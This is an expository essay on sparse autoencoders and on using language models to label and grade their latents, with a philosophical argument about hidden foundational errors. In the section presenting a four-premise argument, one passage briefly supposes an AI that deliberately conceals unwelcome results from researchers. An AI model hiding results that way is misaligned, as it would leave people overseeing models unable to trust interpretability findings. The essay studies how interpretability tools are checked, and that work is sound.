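# Automating Sparse-Autoencoder Interpretability While Its Foundations Are Disputed

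## Sparse autoencoders and the argument against scaling them by automation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It reconstructs that activity by adding together a few active units from a very large set, and researchers hope each unit will match something a person can put into words. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which computations a trained network performs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe this work as three steps: split the network into parts, describe what each part does, then test the descriptions. SAEs do the splitting, and language models now do much of the describing and testing because there are millions of parts. Critics think the splitting itself may be wrong, and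 that handing the later steps to AI makes such a mistake harder to see.

### Neurons with several meanings

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. We can treat this list as a vector in a space with one dimension per entry. In some parts of the network, each entry passes separately through a nonlinear function, which makes it a distinct unit that researchers call a neuron. Other parts have no such natural units. One is the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. An engineer could scramble its entries and undo the scrambling in the weights that take them as input without changing the model's behavior.

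The obvious way to study a network is one neuron at a time. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for the image classifier InceptionV1 in *Zoom In* and found many neurons that made sense, such as detectors for curves at a particular angle. They also found one that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images they generated to excite that neuron as strongly as possible showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no subtle theme connecting them. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and language models have them too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

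Polysemantic neurons make it hard to follow a computation from one layer to the next. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

### The superposition hypothesis

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out an explanation that Olah's group had already suggested for why a network would end up like this. It starts from features, the concepts or variables that the model itself is thought to use. They had trouble defining the word and settled on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, a definition they conceded is slightly circular. They proposed that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The stronger the feature, the further the activation vector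 extends along its direction, and when several features are present, their vectors add up. Researchers call this part of the explanation the linear representation hypothesis.

Under the superposition hypothesis, networks also store more features than they have neurons, by using directions that overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that when features far outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron, so neurons must respond to mixtures. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, which leaves room for the extra features. Because these directions overlap, an active feature interferes with its neighbours by making them look slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, overlapping features are seldom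 active together and interference stays low.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small networks with five features of differing importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

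If the hypothesis holds for real language models, we should expect polysemantic neurons, and the features still exist along directions that match no single neuron. Older methods cannot list them. Principal component analysis, for instance, returns at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, so listing the features requires a method that can return more.

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, first tried to avoid polysemantic neurons by training models that had no superposition. The neurons were still polysemantic, because a neuron with two meanings can give better predictions than a neuron with one. For example, a model might have one on-off neuron and four equally likely situations to distinguish, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average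 loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two of the situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. So the team left the model as it was and looked for directions in its activations after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds its directions

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, state the assumption behind the method openly. Suppose that every activation vector is a sum of a few vectors from a large, unknown set, and that this set consists of the model's true features. The task is then to recover the set from the sums alone. An SAE attempts this in two stages. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero:

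$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Here *x* is the activation vector, with *n* entries. *W*<sub>enc</sub> is a matrix of learned weights with *M* rows, where *M* is much larger than *n*, and *b*<sub>enc</sub> is a list of *M* learned offsets. The function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The output *f*(*x*) has *M* entries, one for each unit of the SAE, and the entry *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the strength with which unit *i* fires on this token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

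$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of unit *i*, *b*<sub>dec</sub> is a fixed learned offset, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. A unit together with its direction and its activations is called a latent, and the full set of *M* directions is called the dictionary. Early papers used "feature" for both the SAE's units and the model's own variables. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) reserve "latent" for the units in *Gemma Scope*, a collection of open SAEs from Google DeepMind, to avoid assuming that the units match the model's variables.

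Training adjusts all these numbers, over billions of tokens, to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, weighted by λ, a number the researcher picks to set how much sparsity counts against accuracy. Each direction has length one in this version. Without a rule like this, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without making the activations any sparser. Lieberum and colleagues instead penalise the number of active latents, and give each latent a threshold below which it stays at zero.

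A made-up case shows the loss at work. Take a layer with three neurons and a dictionary of five latents. Latents 1, 2 and 3 simply copy the three neurons. Latent 4 has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and fires on legal language; latent 5 has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and fires on French. The offsets are zero. On a token in a French court ruling the activation vector is (1.2, 2.2, 0.8). One way to rebuild it is with two active latents:

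2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8)

The second neuron's value of 2.2 combines 1.6 from legal language and 0.6 from French, so the neuron looks polysemantic on its own. Three latents that copy the neurons, firing at 1.2, 2.2 and 0.8, also rebuild the vector perfectly. But with λ at 0.1, their loss is 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the two latents that represent legal language and French. If the same combinations recur over many tokens, training will favour the directions for legal language and French.

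Now suppose that the network computes with its three neurons separately and has no variable for legal language or for French. None of the numbers change, because the loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity but has no term for whether the latents are the variables the model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also treats recovering a model's real structure as separate from success on the training objective. Researchers who built the method have acknowledged this. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and took no side. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) presents dictionary learning as the natural approach "if one believes these hypotheses", meaning linear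 representation and superposition.

Researchers therefore have to check the latents by other means after training, and some latents do well. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fires. When they subtracted the latent from the model's activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron that tracked the latent most closely fired on a mix of non-English languages. The effect on predictions is stronger evidence than the rest, because the SAE had no access to the model's outputs during training. But they chose this latent because it was easy to test, and a check this thorough takes a lot of human time.

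### Why nobody labels a dictionary by hand

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts out with only a number. To label it, someone has to read the passages on which it fires and write a short description of what activates it. *Towards Monosemanticity* mainly studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One author graded by hand how well explanations fitted a sample of 412 activation ranges across 162 latents and neurons, and the team called the approach "labor intensive". Later dictionaries are much larger. Those in Gemma Scope run from about 16,000 latents to about a million, and the main release holds more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. At ten minutes per latent, labelling 16,000 would take one person well over a year of full-time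 work. Labelling the largest Claude dictionary would take close to a thousand years, even without the 65 percent of its latents that never fired in a test sample of ten million tokens. Google's Gemma Scope 2 (2025) covers every size of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). A language model can write the labels far more cheaply. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of a million labels at about 200 US dollars, before the cost of having a model grade them.

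### The argument in four premises

Automated labelling therefore looks like the only way to make use of dictionaries this large. The critics' case against relying on it takes four premises and a conclusion:

1. Automated labelling multiplies results that presuppose the dictionary.
2. The presuppositions are in serious doubt.
3. The scores that steer the automation cannot reveal that the presuppositions are false.
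4. Only conceptual work driven by humans would reveal it.

*Conclusion:* Delegating the work to AI can increase output while hiding a foundational error.

A foundational error is a mistake in the assumptions that a whole research community shares (its paradigm), as distinct from a wrong label or a badly trained dictionary. The distinction matters for premise 1. If a language model mislabels 5 percent of a million latents, that makes 50,000 mistakes, and more checking will find more of them. If the latents do not match anything the model uses, then even the accurate labels tell us little about its computations, and another million will not help. Star charts are a fair comparison. An astronomer can describe every constellation correctly and state exactly which stars belong to it, though most constellations group stars that have no physical connection. (Sailors steered by them all the same,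 which is roughly what defenders of SAEs as a limited tool have in mind.)

The dictionary presupposes that the model's variables are directions, that there are many more of them than neurons, and that each is active so rarely that a sparse description is likely to be the right one. Critics can cite people inside the field in support of premise 2. Sharkey and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes several leading SAE researchers, wrote that it remains unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful". Google DeepMind deprioritised its SAE research the same year. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have since questioned whether neurons needed replacing.

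Premise 3 concerns the label score, which measures how well a label predicts when its latent fires. The label is scored against the latent's own activity, so a label for a meaningless latent can in principle score well if the latent fires in a describable pattern. On this point, critics cite *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), which compares trained networks with networks whose weights are random.

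The argument does not require an AI that intends to deceive anyone. It applies even if the language model writes the best available label for every latent it receives. Replacing the model with a thousand conscientious human annotators who follow the same instructions would not affect whether premises 1 to 3 are true. An AI that deliberately concealed unwelcome results would be a separate danger and would need separate evidence.

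This makes the argument depend heavily on premise 4, the only premise about who does the work. Premise 4 can be false even if premises 1 to 3 are true. Suppose automated labelling has filled a database with high-scoring labels for a worthless dictionary. A second automated system could ignore the label scores and test whether the latents help to detect harmful requests, comparing them with a simple classifier trained on the raw activations. Or it could repeat the whole labelling procedure on a network with random weights. Either test might reveal the error without any new conceptual work by a human. Sharkey and colleagues call for greater conceptual clarity about how to split up networks, but that does not settle whether people or machines must supply the concepts. If premise 4 is false, the first three still amount to a serious objection to label scores, and the remedy would be to guide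 the automation with different tests.

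## How language models write and grade labels

According to premise 1, automated labelling increases the number of results that take the dictionary for granted. Whether it does depends on what the language models are given and what they can change. The basic method has barely changed in three years, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes it in two steps. First, a language model reads sample passages on which a latent fires and writes a description, typically 10 to 20 tokens long. Then the model uses only that description to predict where the latent fires in other text.

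### From neurons to latents

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI devised the method to describe neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to Atkinson and Feucht's university course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a given neuron most strongly. GPT-4 wrote a short label for the neuron. A separate run of GPT-4, given only that label, then guessed the neuron's activation on every token of further text. A label scored higher when the guesses tracked the real activations more closely.

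In an announcement with the same title, OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons and said that the vast majority scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3 percent, had a label scoring at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) soon found errors in even the most confident labels.

Polysemantic neurons were a likely cause of low scores, since no short label can cover several unrelated subjects. So Bills and colleagues also tried labelling directions that they could adjust. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 label it, shifted the direction to better match the activations predicted from the label, and repeated. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons of that layer. But this process favours directions that GPT-4 can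 easily describe, so a high score is weak evidence that GPT-2 uses them.

Later in 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. applied the method to SAE latents. The directions now came from the SAE, and labelling no longer changed them.

### Writing a label

Paulo and colleagues turned this into an open-source pipeline that other groups have since reused. It first runs 10 million tokens of web text through the model and the SAE and records every activation. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 15 percent never fired on this text, so the pipeline had no activations to base their labels on.

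For each remaining latent, the pipeline draws 40 passages of 32 tokens, roughly a thousand words in total. It marks the tokens on which the latent fired and lists how strongly it fired on each. An explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B in most of the experiments, reads this and writes the label. One worked example in its prompt contains "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", with the sample answer that the latent fires on common idioms in text with positive sentiment.

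The label depends on which thousand words the language model is given. Paulo and colleagues found that sampling passages from the whole range of activation strengths gives higher scores on average than using only the strongest. For one latent, the strongest passages alone led to a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The wider sample added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the resulting broader label predicted firing much better. For another latent, the wider sample made the label worse. The strongest passages were plainly about food and leftovers, but the wider sample produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that predicted firing barely better than guessing.

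### Grading a label

The original grade is the simulation score. A scorer model reads the label and predicts an activation *s<sub>t</sub>* for every token *t* in a set of passages. The score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the latent's true activations *a<sub>t</sub>*:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

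The bars denote averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the truth, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it.

Suppose a latent fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". In the sentence "Please don't stop at the bus stop", counting each word as one token, its activations are 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0. A scorer that has only the label "the word 'stop'" predicts 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 6. The correlation between the predictions and the activations is 0.65. It would be the same if the scorer had predicted 3 instead of 6 both times, because correlation ignores scale.

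Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute, and researchers have usually tested it on passages where the latent fires. EleutherAI, a research group that published an early version of the pipeline in July 2024, proposed treating a label as a yes-or-no classifier instead. In a detection test, the scorer reads the label and a mixed batch of whole passages, then picks those where it expects the latent to fire. Firing passages it picks are hits, and non-firing passages it picks are false alarms. Recall is the number of hits divided by the number of firing passages, and precision is the number of hits divided by the number of picks. When the batch has equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, the detection score is the share of all passages that the scorer sorts correctly.

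In an invented example, the "stop" latent from earlier fires on 50 passages and doesn't fire on another 50. Of the firing passages, 30 contain "don't stop" and 20 contain "won't stop".

| Label | Non-firing passages | Hits | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | random text | 48 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| the word "stop" | random text | 49 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
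| "stop" after "don't" | random text | 30 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| the word "stop" | other uses of "stop" | 49 | 45 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The usual test draws non-firing passages at random, and random text rarely contains "stop", so the correct label and the overly broad one tie at 0.97. Paulo and colleagues used 100 firing passages per latent, ten from each tenth of the range of firing strengths, and 100 non-firing ones. The broad label fails only when the non-firing passages resemble the firing ones. EleutherAI saw this problem and tried taking non-firing passages from latents with similar directions, but did not fully account for latents that fire together.

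They also used a variant called fuzzing, in which the scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are right. The same label can score very differently under different methods. One label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A scorer can easily tell a marked web address from other marked text, but simulation requires it to work out which parts of the address the latent fires on.

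In a generated-text test, a model receives the label and writes new sentences that should make the latent fire, and the score is the share that do. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) count a sentence as a success if the latent reaches at least half its highest activation on the ten strongest known passages. Suppose a latent fires on "stop" after words such as "don't" and "won't". The test can expose the label "the word 'stop'" as too broad, because the model will write some sentences about bus stops, which don't make the latent fire. It does not penalise the label "'stop' after 'don't'" for being too narrow, because every sentence written to that label fires the latent and none of them tests "won't". That is why Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

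All these tests concern the text that makes a latent fire, but some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. For such cases, they amplify the latent while the model generates text. Their intervention score measures how much more likely a scorer rates the label when given the altered text instead of normal text.

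### What a million labels cost

EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that labelling 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost 1,300 US dollars with Llama 3.1, compared with about 200,000 dollars by earlier methods. Grading labels now costs much more than writing them. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give, Llama can write 100,000 labels for about 20 dollars, but grading them by detection on 100 passages each costs 588 dollars. Grading by simulation costs between 3,600 and 18,700 dollars, depending on how the scorer returns its predictions. In a small real case, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gives a cost of about 50 dollars for 540 latents, including 45 dollars for grading.

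The word "multiplies" in premise 1 is therefore fair. At these prices, anyone who trains a dictionary can afford to label all of it, whether or not it is worth labeling.

### Agents that test their own labels

A one-shot explainer gets no feedback on whether its label is right. OpenAI said in 2023 that it ultimately wanted models to form, test and revise hypotheses as human researchers do, and several groups have since built agents that do this for latents.

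SAGE, which Han and colleagues built on GPT-5, starts with several candidate labels for a latent. For each label, it writes a test sentence, runs it through the model and measures the latent's activation. It then accepts the label, rejects it, refines it or tries a different test. The label for one latent in the model Qwen3-4B on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, described English negative contractions ending in "n't". In SAGE's tests, the latent activated on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't".

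Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with Neuronpedia's on ten latents from each of four layers in each of three models. The largest gain was at layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, where the share of generated sentences that fired the latent rose from 0.12 to 0.67. Simulation scores improved less, and in one of the twelve comparisons they did not improve. This is unsurprising because SAGE refines its labels by writing sentences that should fire the latent, and the generated-text test grades labels the same way.

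InterpAgent also chooses which latents to study. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes how a user can ask for latents related to Spanish or explosives without knowing where they are. One part of the system looks for latents that fire differently on different groups of prompts. Another part tests each candidate label on 12 prompts that should make the latent fire and 12 matched controls, then ranks the labels on seven measures.

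With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a revised label beat the original for 79 percent of latents. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent wrote up to four revisions per latent. If all four and the original were equally good, a revision would still rank first about 80 percent of the time. The individual cases are more persuasive. For example, one latent's original label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the latent mainly fired on informal French.

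Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent called DAFI that describes what makes a latent fire, what the latent promotes in the output when amplified, and how the two are connected. Among 215 latents with good descriptions of both input and output, the two meanings differed in 70.7 percent of cases. One latent fires on tourism and promotes place names such as Malibu and Kauai. Another fires on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", and the agent found no connection between the two. A label based only on the passages that make these latents fire would have missed what they promote.

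DAFI uses about 758,000 tokens per latent, roughly forty times what the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues uses to write one label and grade it by detection on 100 passages. At that rate, covering a dictionary of 16,384 latents would take more than 12 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, which used 13.3 million tokens per latent when they set no token limit. So far, researchers have used agents to examine samples of dictionaries, and they still use the one-shot recipe to label latents in bulk.

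### Choices made before the first label

Before a language model can label an SAE's latents, someone has to train the SAE and choose the layer, the number of latents and how sparsely they fire. The amount of computation required often determines these choices. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that Templeton and colleagues trained on a single layer in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet partly because SAEs require a lot of computation. They add that the SAE fixes the number of latents but does not limit how similar two of them may be, so latents that each make sense alone can be hard to tell apart.

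The size of a dictionary also affects how reliably its latents fire on similar text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested this without using labels. It showed a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires, had the model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also fired the latent. In one dictionary of a million latents, 82 of the 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9 fired on no more than half of the imitations. Human judges found the failed imitations nearly as convincing as real firing passages, rating 79 percent of them indistinguishable from real ones, compared with 83 percent of the real passages. Across SAEs on the same layer, with between 65,000 and a million latents, latents in wider dictionaries fired on fewer of the imitations on average. An explainer that sees one latent from one dictionary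 cannot detect this trend.

The explainer's instructions reflect the assumption that each latent deserves one description. The prompt that Paulo and colleagues use includes the line "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." Agents have already relaxed this rule. SAGE can accept several labels for one latent, and InterpAgent flags a latent as polysemantic when different labels do equally well. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a language model to group latents with similar labels and studies the groups, because single latents were often uninformative even when their labels were correct.

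An agent can also change which layer it examines if trained SAEs are available for several layers. InterpAgent searched three layers of Gemma 2 for latents related to code, mathematics and harmful content. An agent could also compare existing SAEs of different sizes and sparsities, but none of these systems is set up to do this.

None of these systems can replace the dictionary either. When a label fails, DAFI can narrow it, add exclusions, write harder test prompts or amplify the latent at a different point in the text, but it can't train a different SAE. Claude Code could have written the code to train one, but Liu and colleagues gave it the SAE as a preconfigured service and told it to revise until the label passed three quality thresholds. A researcher could remove this limit by changing a page of instructions. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use example passages,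 but it still starts from the direction that the SAE has assigned to a latent.

Human supervision does not by itself remove the restriction. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that language models both write and grade the labels, and their system *DECODE* brings people back in to diagnose failures. Two of its five verdicts are for faults in the SAE. One applies when a latent fires on passages with nothing in common, and the other when two latents divide a concept arbitrarily. Retraining the SAE is the natural response to either fault, but *DECODE* does not include it. Premise 1 therefore holds for automated labelling as people currently do it, though it would not hold for an agent allowed to train another dictionary or work without one.

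### Why critics need labels too

The best argument for automation is that automatic labels are useful as hypotheses if someone can test them. Ronge and colleagues, who are critical of the method, report that researchers at Anthropic have suggested treating the labels only as hypotheses about what latents correspond to. For example, SAGE could refute the label about "n't" contractions because an earlier pipeline had written it down.

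It is not clear that people would write better labels than language models. On a sample of 100 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that human labels and Llama's labels had the same median detection score, 0.74, while labels assigned at random scored 0.51. At 0.74, the scorer still sorts about one passage in four wrongly. People would also label far fewer latents. Kim and colleagues note that studies typically inspect around a hundred by hand. If a fault affects one latent in a thousand, a random sample of that size will miss it about nine times in ten. Without automatic labels, neither critics nor defenders of a dictionary could say much about most of its latents.

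Another point in the method's favour is that it can cast doubt on the units it labels, if it has others to compare them with. Although Arora and colleagues have since reopened the question of whether neurons were really the problem, the first large run of automated labelling did produce evidence against them. GPT-4's labels fitted most of GPT-2's neurons badly, and when Bills and colleagues let the system search for other directions, those scored nearly five times as high.

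## What it would mean for the paradigm to be valid or mistaken

It is less clear what would count as evidence against sparse autoencoders (SAEs) than against neurons, because the answer depends on assumptions about the network that people who use SAEs do not all share.

### Paradigms and anomalies

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used "paradigm" for achievements that "for a time provide model problems and solutions to a community of practitioners". For example, eighteenth-century physicists learned from Newton's *Opticks* that light consists of particles, so they looked for the pressure that light exerts on solid bodies, which early wave theorists did not do. Kuhn called research that builds on such an achievement "normal science". Researchers doing it take the foundations for granted, which frees them to work on detailed problems.

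Kuhn's chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* describes an anomaly as a case where nature violates a paradigm's expectations. Röntgen discovered X-rays after noticing that a screen in his laboratory glowed when it should have stayed dark. At least one other investigator had seen the same glow but discovered nothing from it.

Standard tests can also hide an anomaly. In the 1770s, chemists tested air by mixing two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measuring how much gas was left. Ordinary air left about one volume, and they expected any other gas to leave more. Oxygen also left about one volume, so Priestley and Lavoisier both took it for a form of ordinary air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried more nitric oxide and found that almost nothing was left. The test had worked well on the gases chemists knew, but in relying on it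 they assumed that no gas behaved as oxygen does. Critics of label scores have a similar worry. Kuhn still thought scientists should keep standard tests, because he believed research was impossible without them.

### Whether interpretability has a paradigm

Researchers often describe mechanistic interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has no agreed foundations yet. Sharkey (2025) disagrees in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, arguing that the field took almost all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the study of cognition through networks of simple units. Reading the passages that most strongly activate a latent resembles Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 search for the stimuli that excite a neuron, and switching off part of a model resembles a lesion experiment. Neuroscientists were also using sparse coding, the idea behind SAEs, in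 the 1990s.

Within this inherited paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves". From about 2012 to 2021, researchers studied individual neurons, until polysemantic neurons blocked their progress. Since 2022 they have worked on superposition and SAEs. He thinks this second wave entered a crisis in 2025, with Google DeepMind's disappointing results as the final trigger.

*mech interp lacks good paradigms* takes the opposite view and explains why with a joke. Someone studying a physical system finds a quantity that goes up when the system gets warmer and also when two different gases mix, and concludes that it "must be polysemantic". The quantity is presumably entropy, which seems to combine unrelated things only to someone who lacks the concept. If interpretability researchers are in that position, some of the neurons they call polysemantic may have a single meaning that nobody has thought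 of.

Much of this dispute is about the word "paradigm". In a reply to Sharkey, Adam Shai suggested that people who say "pre-paradigmatic" often mean that the field has no *good* paradigm, and Sharkey granted that the question is subjective. Kuhn himself changed his mind on a related point, writing in a 1969 postscript that even the competing schools of an immature science have paradigms, and that the kind of paradigm changes as the science matures.

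A more useful example in the postscript is nineteenth-century chemistry. Chemists relied on rules that Dalton's atomic theory had made common property, such as the rule that elements combine in fixed proportions, but many of them disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Researchers could likewise share a dictionary while disagreeing about whether its latents are features of the model. So it helps to list what an SAE user might believe.

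### Five commitments

The full SAE programme makes five claims about language models:

1. *Features exist.* The model works with distinct variables that someone could in principle list. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* treats the lack of a satisfactory definition of "feature" as the source of many of the field's other problems.
2. *Features are directions.* Each one has a single direction in activation space and varies only in strength. A model that arranged the days of the week around a circle would break this rule, because a circle takes up two dimensions.
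3. *Features are sparse.* Each is absent from most tokens, which is the reason for preferring a description with few active latents.
4. *One dictionary captures them.* There is a single complete list at a single level of detail, and training for accuracy and sparsity finds it.
5. *The model computes with them.* Later layers use these directions, and an account of the model's reasoning can use them as its steps.

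A person can accept some of these and reject others. For instance, a model could store the day of the week on a circle and still compute with distinct, sparse features. An SAE might cover the circle with several latents, each firing on a different arc. Every latent could have an accurate label, but the labels would not show that the latents belong together.

Superposition is a further claim, and the 2026 dispute over neurons is partly about that.

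People also differ in how strongly they hold these commitments. Kuhn observed that scientists may treat a model as a literal description or as a helpful comparison, as when they picture gas molecules as tiny billiard balls. Someone who treats all five commitments as helpful comparisons claims only that it is useful to treat a network *as if* it had sparse features. Evidence that SAEs do not help with anything would refute that claim, but evidence that the features are not literally there would not.

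### Four kinds of success

Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four results that papers on SAEs often conflate, although any one of them can hold while another fails. *Recoverability* means the method finds the structure that generated the activations, when that structure is known. *Semantic interpretability* means a description predicts when a latent fires, or what it does, well enough to rule out other descriptions. *Mechanistic faithfulness* means an explanation identifies a computation that the unedited model performs. *Behavioural utility* means success at a stated task.

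Researchers can measure recoverability directly only on synthetic data generated from a known dictionary, because nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model. In one such experiment with 128 features, an SAE that keeps the *K* strongest latents on each input recovered 98.4 percent of the features when *K* was 20, but only 23.4 percent when *K* was 50.

Even perfect recovery would not guarantee that latents are interpretable, faithful or useful. A latent can recover a direction in synthetic data and still have no meaningful label, because the direction may not correspond to anything that words can describe. If the activations are sums of three directions but later layers do not use one of them, the latent for that direction is correct but unfaithful, because it plays no part in the model's answer. And if signs of a harmful request are spread over 300 correctly recovered features,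 a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, might detect such requests from the raw activations with much less effort.

An accurate label for a latent does not guarantee that the latent is faithful to the model's computation. For example, a latent may fire on all French text and nothing else, which makes "French text" an accurate label, even if the model's later layers never use the latent's direction.

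A latent can also be described accurately and still be of little use. On CLaS-Bench, which tests how well a method controls the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answers, steering with a direction computed from raw activations scored 84.5, while the same technique applied through an SAE scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. Still, a latent correctly labeled "Spanish text" could be a poor way to get an answer in Spanish.

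Finally, faithfulness and utility do not imply each other. If a model computes the same thing along two routes, a latent on one route may be a true part of the computation, yet switching it off changes nothing because the other route still produces the result. Conversely, LangSAE removes language-related components from text embeddings so that a search in one language finds documents in another, and it can do this well without explaining how the embedding model works. Utility also depends heavily on the setting. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that one SAE-based method for classifying sentiment gained 37 points with one prompt template and 3 points with another.

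Disagreements about SAEs are easier to follow with these four results in mind. Someone who defends SAEs as a limited tool only has to show that they are useful, while someone who wants to read a model's reasoning from its latents has to show that the latents represent that reasoning faithfully.

### Three levels of error

The level of an error depends on the smallest change that would correct it. Correcting a *label error* requires only a better description. Correcting a *dictionary error* requires training a new dictionary, perhaps with more data, a different size or a different objective, but keeps all five commitments. Correcting a *foundational error* requires giving up at least one of those commitments.

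Ronge and colleagues provide an easy case from open SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. By their criteria, a latent that represents a concept should fire when the concept appears in the input, and changing the latent should change the concept's role in the output. A latent in layer 18, labelled as mentions of coffee, met both criteria. It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and when they amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

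A latent in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin" because it was responding to the token "coff". Ronge and colleagues then suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket".

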